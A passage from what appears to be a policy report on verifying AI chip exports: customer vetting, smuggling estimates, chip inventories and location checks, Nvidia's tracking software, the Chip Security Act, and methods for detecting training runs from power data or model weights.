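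The supplier in that case apparently knew the end user well. Under the November rule, such a supplier would have to check whether Chinese companies were behind its customer's customers, even if the supplier itself had a Chinese parent. BIS can demand the supplier's records, but the system still relies on companies to investigate sales they want to make.

### Cost, confidentiality and competition

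Operators worry most about delay. The head of an Asian company that rents out AI chips told Kok and Latiff that extra scrutiny could delay its access to them. Large cloud companies already employ lawyers and compliance staff, while a small one might have to hire an outside firm for every complicated customer.

But the cost of investigating a customer looks modest compared with the largest orders. At $2.23 an hour per H100, a customer at BIS's threshold would pay almost $15 million a year, so even a $100,000 investigation would cost less than 1% of that. An operator with fewer than 758 H100s and no links to other sites can't exceed the threshold, whoever its customers are. The burden is heavier for medium-sized companies, which have to ask many customers about their ownership to find the few that are restricted.

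Confidentiality is harder to protect. A data center's customer list is valuable, and under the rule the operator would give information about its customers to a supplier that may also sell to its competitors. The basic check doesn't require access to a tenant's data or models, but telling a supplier that a particular company is about to rent 20,000 chips reveals a good deal about that company's plans. BIS could reduce the problem by letting an independent auditor confirm the results of the checks or letting operators report directly to the agency. Operators can ask for either change while BIS is accepting comments.

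Nvidia has long argued that restrictions will drive customers to its foreign competitors. In the short term, those competitors can't replace it. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. A chip executive in Singapore told Kok and Latiff that other customers would probably replace some of the lost Chinese business.

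Most of that objection concerns refusing Chinese customers, which is a separate decision from identifying them. BIS could require thorough checks and still grant most licenses. Some lawful customers will still prefer a provider that asks fewer questions, and if Huawei can eventually export enough chips, more providers will be able to offer lighter checks.

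## Finding out where the chips are

Checking a customer is of little use if the chips aren't where the operator says they are. Suppose a supplier ships 10,000 B200s to a data center in Malaysia, and an inspector later counts 7,000. The other 3,000 could be in a warehouse, at another of the operator's sites or in China. To find out, the inspector needs an inventory of which chips are at which site and when they moved.

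Governments would need such a list even if nobody smuggled chips. BIS has to know roughly how many chips a site has before it can judge whether Chinese tenants might be using more than the November rule allows. Governments would also need the list to check compliance with an agreed limit on training runs.

### What goes into an inventory

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a central registry that could record each chip's serial number, its buyer, and the site or country where it is installed. Brass and Aarne wrote that export control officials had no reliable way to learn where chips ended up. An overseer could fill in such a registry from several sources, all of which have gaps.

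| Source | What an overseer can learn | What an overseer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export records | The buyer, the number of chips and the declared destination | Anything that happens after delivery |
| Permits and customs declarations | Which chips lawfully enter or leave a country | Chips that someone moves without declaring them |
| Serial numbers | Which sale a particular chip came from | The chip's location, until someone reads the number |
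| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | Moves before and after the visit |
| Signal-delay check | That a running chip is within a certain distance | Chips in transit, in storage or switched off |

A serial number can help investigators even after a chip has gone missing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that Bloomberg used one to trace Blackwell hardware in Shanghai to the server maker Gigabyte, which then said it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025. Investigators therefore know which sale to examine, but Gigabyte's statement doesn't establish who moved the servers afterwards.

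Inspectors don't have to read every serial number at a site. If 10% of the listed chips are missing, an inspector who picks 30 numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 96% chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.96

If only 1% of the chips are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 to be similarly confident. The inspector has to choose which ones to check, since a dishonest operator would offer only chips it still has.

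### Estimates of smuggling

Without a registry, analysts can only estimate how many chips smugglers have taken to China. In April 2026 Epoch AI put the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated both flows. For the first, it counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that the authorities and journalists had discovered only about a quarter of all diversion. Its central estimate was about 530,000.

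Epoch AI estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled in a year. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most handling between 200 and 12,000 chips. After allowing for buyers who import chips without a dealer, its middle estimate was about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, giving more weight to the one based on specific cases. The combined figure is still closer to 700,000 because both estimates include a few very high outcomes, which pull up the average of the two.

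The assumed detection rate matters most. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80%, and the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at the low end as at the high end. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in its list of allegations. One is the US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed show a gap of about 50,000 chips between its imports and Nvidia's count at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows that none of those chips went to China.

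ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is well within Epoch AI's range, but this is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk started from an older estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI used parts of the same work for its count of sellers.

In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list, since the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of what China acquired through lawful imports and its own production. But most of those allegations are unproven, and a complete inventory would settle much of the disagreement.

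### What Singapore and Malaysia check

Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are, because the billing address can be in a different country from the data center. If companies with operations in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's sales but only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically arrived there, about 95% of the hardware sold through Singapore went elsewhere. Much of this is presumably ordinary trade, since a multinational can order chips through its Singapore office for data centers in other countries.

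In February 2025, Singapore police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men in a $390 million fraud case. Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025) reports that the case involved Dell and Supermicro servers suspected of going through Malaysia to China. Malaysia's trade minister at the time said investigators had found no evidence that the chips reached the Malaysian data center named as their destination. Kok and Latiff report that Singapore charged a fifth person in November 2026, apparently in the same case.

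The United States asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export advanced American AI chips or send them through the country. It still doesn't require a license to import them, and it doesn't make data centers identify their end users, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* explains. The permits therefore give Malaysia a record of legal shipments out of the country, but not of how many chips each data center should have.

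Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on November 12, 2026 that the government plans a law requiring disclosure of data centers' chip imports and electricity use. The government also wants to know the operators and locations of all 117 approved projects, 55 of which are running. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that Johari didn't say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

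Electricity use can reveal an implausible chip declaration, but it can't give a reliable count on its own. A cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips draws 140 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 chips would draw about 19 megawatts. If an operator declared 10,000 chips at a site that never used more than 5 megawatts, officials would have good reason to visit.

Johari later narrowed the plan to chips under US export controls. Chinese-made chips would presumably be exempt, so the register would help enforce American rules but would be an incomplete list of sites that could train a large model. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to put its data center bill before Parliament in 2027, and that the trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers.

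In the meantime, Malaysia is searching customs records for chips that have already left the country. Johari said on November 12 that some tenants had imported chips and re-exported them. Six days later he said he had not yet seen documents showing this, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He also wants the United States to tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips. This is sensible because a good inventory requires both the export reports that American officials receive and information from inside the buildings, which Malaysian officials can enter.

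### Who does the inspecting

BIS would struggle to visit enough sites itself. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, attributes the agency's verification problems largely to a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks the agency would still be short of resources.

BIS can make buyers do some of the tracking as a condition of a license. When the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it made both companies subject to security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). BIS said it would monitor their compliance.

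Avellar suggests that exporters or independent auditors could also inspect sites. BIS would have to create a system for accrediting auditors. A video tour directed by an auditor would cost much less than a visit, but an operator could stage the tour or fake the video with AI. Avellar therefore proposes using cheap automatic checks everywhere and sending people only when something looks wrong.

Host governments affect how quickly inspectors can get in. In China, visits to verify the use of American chipmaking equipment need the authorities' permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and are escorted, according to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. That much notice could give an operator time to rearrange a lot at the site before inspectors arrive. Malaysia has said it will cooperate, and its own officials could reach a site in Johor the same day if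 the law allowed it.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

GPS seems the obvious way to check a chip's location remotely, but its signals are easy to fake and often don't reach the inside of a data center. Brass and Aarne instead recommend timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. A signal in fiber-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond. If an answer arrives 2 milliseconds after the question went out, the signal spent about 1 millisecond traveling each way, so the chip is at most 200 km from the server that asked:

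maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a query to a chip that is meant to be in Johor, just across the strait. China is roughly 2,000 km away, so a signal would need at least 20 milliseconds to get there and back through fiber, and more than 13 even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within 2 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip isn't in China, but not that it is in Malaysia, because part of Indonesia is also within 200 km of Singapore.

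The server also has to identify which chip is answering. Manufacturers can give each chip a secret digital key for signing its replies. An unsigned implementation paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the rest of the process. The server repeats the question, typically 20 times, and uses the fastest answer, because congestion can only slow a signal down. Several servers in different places do the same, and the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap. The system would flag a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days.

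A slow response proves very little about where a chip is, because internet traffic often takes detours. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that traveled about 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. Using real response times, they found that chips might often fail to prove their location even when they are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time under the strictest assumption about signal speed. An overseer should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further.

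This should be less of a problem in Johor, where an answer after 10 milliseconds would still rule out China. The problem is greater near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a server on the nearest part of Taiwan's coast would have to receive an answer within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the Chinese mainland. The unsigned paper recommends more servers in such places. It cites a European experiment that located computers to within about 100 km using 80 servers, but a network for Southeast Asia would need its own tests.

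Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about a fifth of the price of one server cabinet in ByteDance's plan with Aolani. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* mentions that Google reportedly uses something similar to track its own chips.

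A capable government might still deceive such a system, and Brass and Aarne don't claim it would work every time. The system also can't locate a chip that is switched off. But an overseer with a registry can see that a registered chip has stopped reporting and ask the owner why.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this. Its Fleet Intelligence service, generally available since May 2026, uses a program on customers' servers to send data on the chips' health and use to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, according to NVIDIA (2026). It can also check that the hardware is genuine. An early version estimated the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025.

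The software was voluntary at first, which made it nearly useless against smuggling because smugglers could decline to install it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of Southeast Asian companies seeking to become official cloud partners. On November 30 it announced a broader requirement that some specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States use the software to verify their chips in BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

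Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is only half as many as xAI had in Colossus in March 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement takes effect or exactly how the location checks will work in an audit.

It is also unclear how much Nvidia can see. TechCrunch, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the software doesn't give data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock on its own. But Nvidia runs the service that receives the data, so it presumably stores them for the customer without routinely looking at them. It would be useful for oversight to compare the chips Nvidia sold to a company with those the company's software reports, but somebody other than the company would have to do this and investigate any difference.

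### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location or inventory checks by law. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. On December 3, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but in early December it still needed final votes and the president's signature.

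The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Companies may not have to use signal delay. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted regular on-site audits, or certifications from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. If the final law keeps these options, BIS may receive a mixture of paper records and remote checks that it will struggle to compare.

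The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The association has a point about reliability, since nobody has published a test of delay checks on hundreds of thousands of chips in commercial use. But Nvidia has decided to require its own tracking software, which makes it harder to argue that the task is impossible.

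The other main objection is about security. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* reports that Nvidia's security chief wrote in 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", and that Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain a backdoor. Supporters answer that the bill, in a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

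This is a fairly good answer, because a chip can prove its identity and reply to a message without giving anyone the power to turn it off. Extra software still gives hackers another target, and a list of every large cluster would be valuable to a foreign military, so whoever keeps the records would have to guard them well. The objection will be stronger against the bill that Foster plans for next year, which would make each advanced chip verify a license before it could connect, because a mistake in that system could shut down a lawful data center.

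### The right place and the wrong user

Even a perfect inventory wouldn't show who is using the chips. A chip in Johor that responds to a signal from Singapore within 2 milliseconds does so whether it is working for a Malaysian hospital or training a model for a developer in Beijing. The unsigned paper on location verification explicitly excludes rented chips in permitted countries.

Such rentals are common. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times. Confidentiality agreements often keep operators from naming their customers. If ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani had gone ahead, all 36,000 chips could have passed a location check every day while ByteDance trained on them.

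## Finding out what the chips are used for

An overseer may know where a cluster is and which company rents it without knowing whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' queries. Data transfers in and out of the cluster may offer clues, because a developer that trains abroad has to send in its training data and usually wants to transfer the trained model back to its home country.

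### Data in, weights out

Before a training run, the developer copies its training data to storage inside the data center. During the run, the chips read this data and regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that let the developer resume after a failure. A checkpoint is usually several times larger than the finished weights because it also includes numbers the training software needs to continue. Developers normally keep checkpoints close to the chips, so this traffic stays in the building. At the end, the developer downloads the weights, though it may not need to if it serves its users from the same site.

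Huang and Lin (2025) report in a Wall Street Journal article, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, that four engineers from an unnamed Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program because they knew major changes would be hard to make abroad. They came home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

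Accounts of the amount of data differ. The Journal's wording supports a total of 80 terabytes, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive, which is an ordinary capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes because it takes 80 terabytes to be the capacity of each of the 60 drives. The engineers thought that sending the data over the internet could take months, which suggests the larger figure but is also consistent with the smaller one. Sending 80 terabytes would take two months at about 120 megabits a second, and a company's connection out of China could easily be that slow. AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) shows that the Malaysian government was looking into the story a week after it appeared.

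On a good connection, none of these transfers would take very long except the disputed 4.8 petabytes. The table assumes 10 gigabits a second, a speed that a large data center can easily offer one customer. For 60 terabytes of text, the calculation is:

(60 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 48,000 seconds ≈ 13 hours

| What moves | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
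|---|---|---|
| A large text dataset | 60 terabytes | 13 hours |
| The engineers' drives, as the Journal describes them | 80 terabytes | 18 hours |
| The same drives at 80 terabytes each | 4.8 petabytes | 44 days |
| A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3, at one byte per weight | 2.8 terabytes | 37 minutes |

Ordinary cloud customers move as much data as AI developers. A video service with 2,000 people watching at 5 megabits a second fills a 10-gigabit-per-second connection for as long as they watch. A hospital group backing up its scans can upload as much as a developer with a training dataset. An overseer looking for large transfers would mostly find customers like these, and could easily miss the transfer of a model's weights, which matters most and takes only minutes.

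If traffic is encrypted, someone monitoring the line can see the addresses at both ends, the timing and the volume, but not whether a file is a dataset or a backup. If the tenant encrypts its storage and keeps the keys, the operator can't read the files on the disks. The chips need readable data to work on, but recent Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing that can shield even that data from the operator. Banks use the same protections, so encryption isn't suspicious in itself.

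### What the law lets a regulator demand

Data-protection law is a limited obstacle to oversight. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protect information about identifiable people, which generally doesn't include the number of chips a company rents or the electricity they use. Companies can give even personal data to an authority with a legal right to demand it. Training data is more sensitive because web pages, photographs and customer records are full of personal details, and a regulator would need a good reason to read them.

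Rules on international transfers cause more trouble. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data must generally be based on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. China's Data Security Law requires organizations to get official approval before giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored in China. This requirement doesn't apply to a copy on a server in Johor, but it does apply to the developer's project files in Beijing. Malaysian officials are therefore in a better position than American ones to ask an independent Malaysian operator for records of the training run itself, if Malaysian law gives them the power.

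Officials don't normally learn about the finished model from an export license application either, because BIS no longer controls model weights when they are sent home.

### What an operator can see without reading anything

Every operator has to know how many chips a tenant has reserved, of what type and for how long, if only to send the bill. These figures set an upper limit on the size of any training run. Suppose the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s and the engineers used all of them for 90 days at 40% of peak speed:

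2,400 × 9.9×10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8×10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 7×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and only about 1.5% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The Journal doesn't specify the chips or the length of the rental, but the operator would have records of both. From those records alone, a regulator could rule out a frontier training run at a site of this size.

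For a much larger rental, the upper limit isn't enough, because a popular chatbot could keep all the chips busy. The operator can then look at power use and at the traffic between chips. During training, chips repeatedly pause to combine their results, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In inference, chips mostly work in smaller groups, each with its own copy of the model, and requests arrive irregularly. Training also takes more computing power for the same amount of text. Inference only runs the model forward, while training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computing power as the forward pass.

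### How well software can recognize training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software can tell when chips are being used for AI training. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked well on types of chip that weren't used to develop it, so a regulator might not need a separate version for every new product.

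An accuracy of 98% can still produce many false alarms. The software caught about 99% of training but also flagged about 3% of other work. If an operator checked 10,000 jobs and 100 of them were training, the software would catch about 99 of those and wrongly flag about 300 others. Because most of these alerts would be false, an alert would give the operator good reason to question a tenant but not enough reason to disconnect it.

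The readings also come from software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could send false ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. The most recognizable moment was the weight update at the end of a training step, which doesn't happen during inference.

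Software can learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a version in which an inspector records a chip's power use during approved inference and later checks that it still looks similar. Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). His software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, although he had never shown it any. It also found all 188 scored periods of training that he had mixed into a day of inference, typically within three seconds.

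Kimpson's method depends on a good initial recording. When he left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the software usually raised alarms almost constantly, so he could tell something was wrong. When the recording included training, the software could miss later training. Even with a good recording, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so an overseer would have to look for patterns across many chips.

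A regulator might prefer one meter for the whole building to thousands of sensors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training, about one cycle a second, in the power use of a simulated data center. Their method found at least 96% of the training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a main training run. At that rate, a single meter would raise about three false alarms a day. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second. They had no measurements from a real data center, and they acknowledge that other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

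Disguising training makes detection less reliable, but it usually also makes the training slower or more expensive. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests, reliability fell to between 43% and 87%.

None of these researchers measured a real cluster of thousands of chips, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at a time. They did detect nearly all of their runs on several chips, and large runs could be easier to recognize because so many chips have to stay synchronized. Scher and Thiergart think measurements like these may be among the most effective options if governments need to verify an agreement soon, because the technology already exists. That seems right for deciding where to send inspectors, but it would be premature to base penalties on the measurements.

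The line between training and inference is also getting less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers get more out of finished models by using more computing power for each answer. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model spends much of its time producing answers that the developer then uses to improve it. For most purposes, the November 2026 rule avoids the problem because it counts access to chips regardless of how the tenant uses them, but an international limit on training would have to distinguish training from inference.

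### Adding up runs across several sites

If a developer spreads its work over several sites, there may be no one who has a full set of records. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that a provider can find a training run across its own data centers fairly easily, but that combining data from different providers is much harder. Moonshot's reported cluster, built from the capacity of at least two cloud companies, is an example of the harder case.

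Suppose a Singapore company rents 400 H100s from one Malaysian operator, and a Malaysian company rents 400 from another. Each rental is below the November rule's threshold of about 758. If both tenants belong to the same Chinese developer and the sites work as one, the total is 800 and the operators need a license. To discover this, someone would have to combine both operators' records and match them by ultimate parent, dates, chip types and connections to other sites. The rule doesn't set up a register for this.

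The connection between the two sites may reveal more about how the chips are used than either site's internet traffic. If the sites had to exchange a terabyte of changes to a model every 10 seconds, they would need a connection of 800 gigabits a second, 80 times the speed assumed in the table. Few ordinary customers would need such a fast connection between two leased halls. But with some training methods, sites exchange results much less often, so a slower connection wouldn't rule out a training run split between them.

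Splitting a very large training run among providers is harder. Heim and colleagues estimated that a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under the threshold they considered, and that this number would rise as training runs grew.

### Stronger proof

A developer that wants to convince a suspicious government may have to offer more than bills and power readings. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that every chip occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights it holds in memory. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights that doesn't reveal them. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. An inspector would later choose chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer which run each fingerprint came from. The inspector could then repeat a small part of that run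 to check whether the declared data and settings produce weights with that fingerprint.

The inspector wouldn't have to look at many chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and a developer secretly uses 53,000 of them, or 5.3%, for a run as large as Grok 4's. If each of those chips has saved at least one fingerprint, an inspector who checks 100 chips has a 99.6% chance of finding one:

1 − 0.947<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.996

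Shavit also proves that spreading the run over more chips doesn't lower the chance of detection. If the developer used twice as many chips for half as long, each chip might be only half as likely to have saved a fingerprint, but the inspector would be twice as likely to pick one of them.

The proposal works only if the chips keep such a log and can't alter it. The inspector also needs a complete list of chips, since a developer could otherwise train on unlisted ones.

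Developers could keep a simpler record with existing software. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which is about paying the owners of training data, describes a ledger that starts with fingerprints of the dataset and of the untrained model. Each later entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. An auditor can check that the chain is intact and leads to the finished model. But the ledger doesn't prove that the developer carried out each training step correctly, so the developer could enter false information from the start.

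Cryptography could close that gap. In a zero-knowledge proof, a developer proves that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers are only beginning to define proofs of training precisely and build prototypes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports that some of the existing methods work only for tiny networks, and that the proofs take a lot of computation. It proposes checking a random sample of the training instead, which takes much less and still makes cheating risky. It also aims to provide a way to show that a developer did not use particular data, which is usually harder than showing that it did.

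A chip could sign reports about itself with a secret key. Nvidia's chips can already prove that they are genuine, but that doesn't show what work they do. Rahman and Tajdari explain that for activity reports to be reliable, the monitoring program would have to be protected against replacement and get its readings from a part of the chip that the operator can't tamper with. The chip would also have to sign the readings in a way that prevents anyone from substituting old ones. The most ambitious design, FlexHEG, would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to check whether the chip's work followed agreed rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG as still at an early design stage.

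As of late 2026, an overseer could start using billing records immediately and test power sensors at a few sites. A ledger is technically easy to keep but proves little unless someone also checks the work behind it. Shavit's logs, cryptographic proofs for large models and signed reports of training all need more development. Even a perfect proof that a developer carried out one run as declared wouldn't show that it hadn't also carried out an undeclared one. To rule that out, the overseer would have to account for every chip's time.

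### What the developer intended

None of these methods can show why a developer is training a model. Courts and regulators usually have to infer intent from what the parties knew, what they agreed to in their contracts, who owns the companies and what the customer declared.

The hard-drive case provides several examples of such evidence. The Chinese developer had first rented through a Singapore subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly, the data center asked the developer to rent through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. For the trip in March, the engineers divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. A court could easily conclude that the companies wanted to avoid attention, but that alone wouldn't show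 that they broke the law, since Chinese companies could generally rent such chips abroad under the usual reading of the rules at the time.

The November rule exempts chips used exclusively for recommender systems, so a lot can depend on their declared use. Suppose ByteDance leased 10,000 H100s for its video feed and trained a video generator on them for eight hours every night, when fewer people were watching. At 40% of peak speed, the training run would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 90 days.

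A power meter might show that the site stayed busy at night, but a recommender system also needs training, and night is a sensible time to do it. Software that recognizes training couldn't identify which model the tenant was training. An inspector would need the list of jobs, the programs and the names of the people with access. The contract could require the tenant to provide these and to keep the recommender system's chips separate from the rest.

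ChinaTalk points out that BIS alone will decide how to interpret and verify the exemption. It quotes Chris McGuire, who warned that a broad interpretation could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The interpretation could affect much of the computing power in Johor, since ByteDance is probably the largest customer there and recommending videos is a large part of its business. BIS could reduce the risk by interpreting "exclusively" strictly and making access to job records a condition of the exemption.

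Military use is harder to establish because the same training run can serve civilian and military purposes. A model that learns to find ships in satellite images can help a port plan its traffic or help a navy choose targets. A general language model can summarize company reports or intelligence reports. The training data, power use and finished weights might be identical in both cases, and the military use may begin only months later, when someone signs a contract with the armed forces.

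An exporter therefore has to look at the customer. A research institute that belongs to the military, a contract with a weapons maker or training data labeled by type of warship would be strong evidence of military use. A link to the state is weaker evidence. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, but universities and hospitals can also have links to the state. BIS's 2025 guidance depended on what the exporter knew about military uses, which would have made it hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The November rule avoids much of this problem because it depends on where the tenant's parent company has its headquarters, but it also covers a great many harmless uses.

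### Which chips trained a finished model

A finished model may contain evidence of the hardware it was trained on, even if nobody observed the training run. Developers often don't disclose which hardware they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable sign of the hardware for more than 40% of the models it examined.

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a method for working out what chips are used for by examining AI models' weights. He concluded that six models from four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group) bear traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies can't legally import into China without a license. The models include DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

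DePue's method relies on the random numbers that a model contains when training begins. A chip generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. But the chip divides the work among its processing units, so the arrangement of the numbers in the model depends on how many units it has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 units for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched. DePue searched for the seed and the type of chip that would reproduce those few.

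According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese account of the report, DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations and then tested the results on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 couldn't reproduce them. A rented GB200 produced a very close match for 13 rows of Kimi K3.

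DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*, which is good evidence that the method works. He also estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. He puts the price of some of these clusters at roughly $200 million to $300 million, enough for about 2,900 to 4,300 chips at his price of $70,000 each. These estimates are less certain because they depend on assumptions about the training data, which can't be read from the random numbers.

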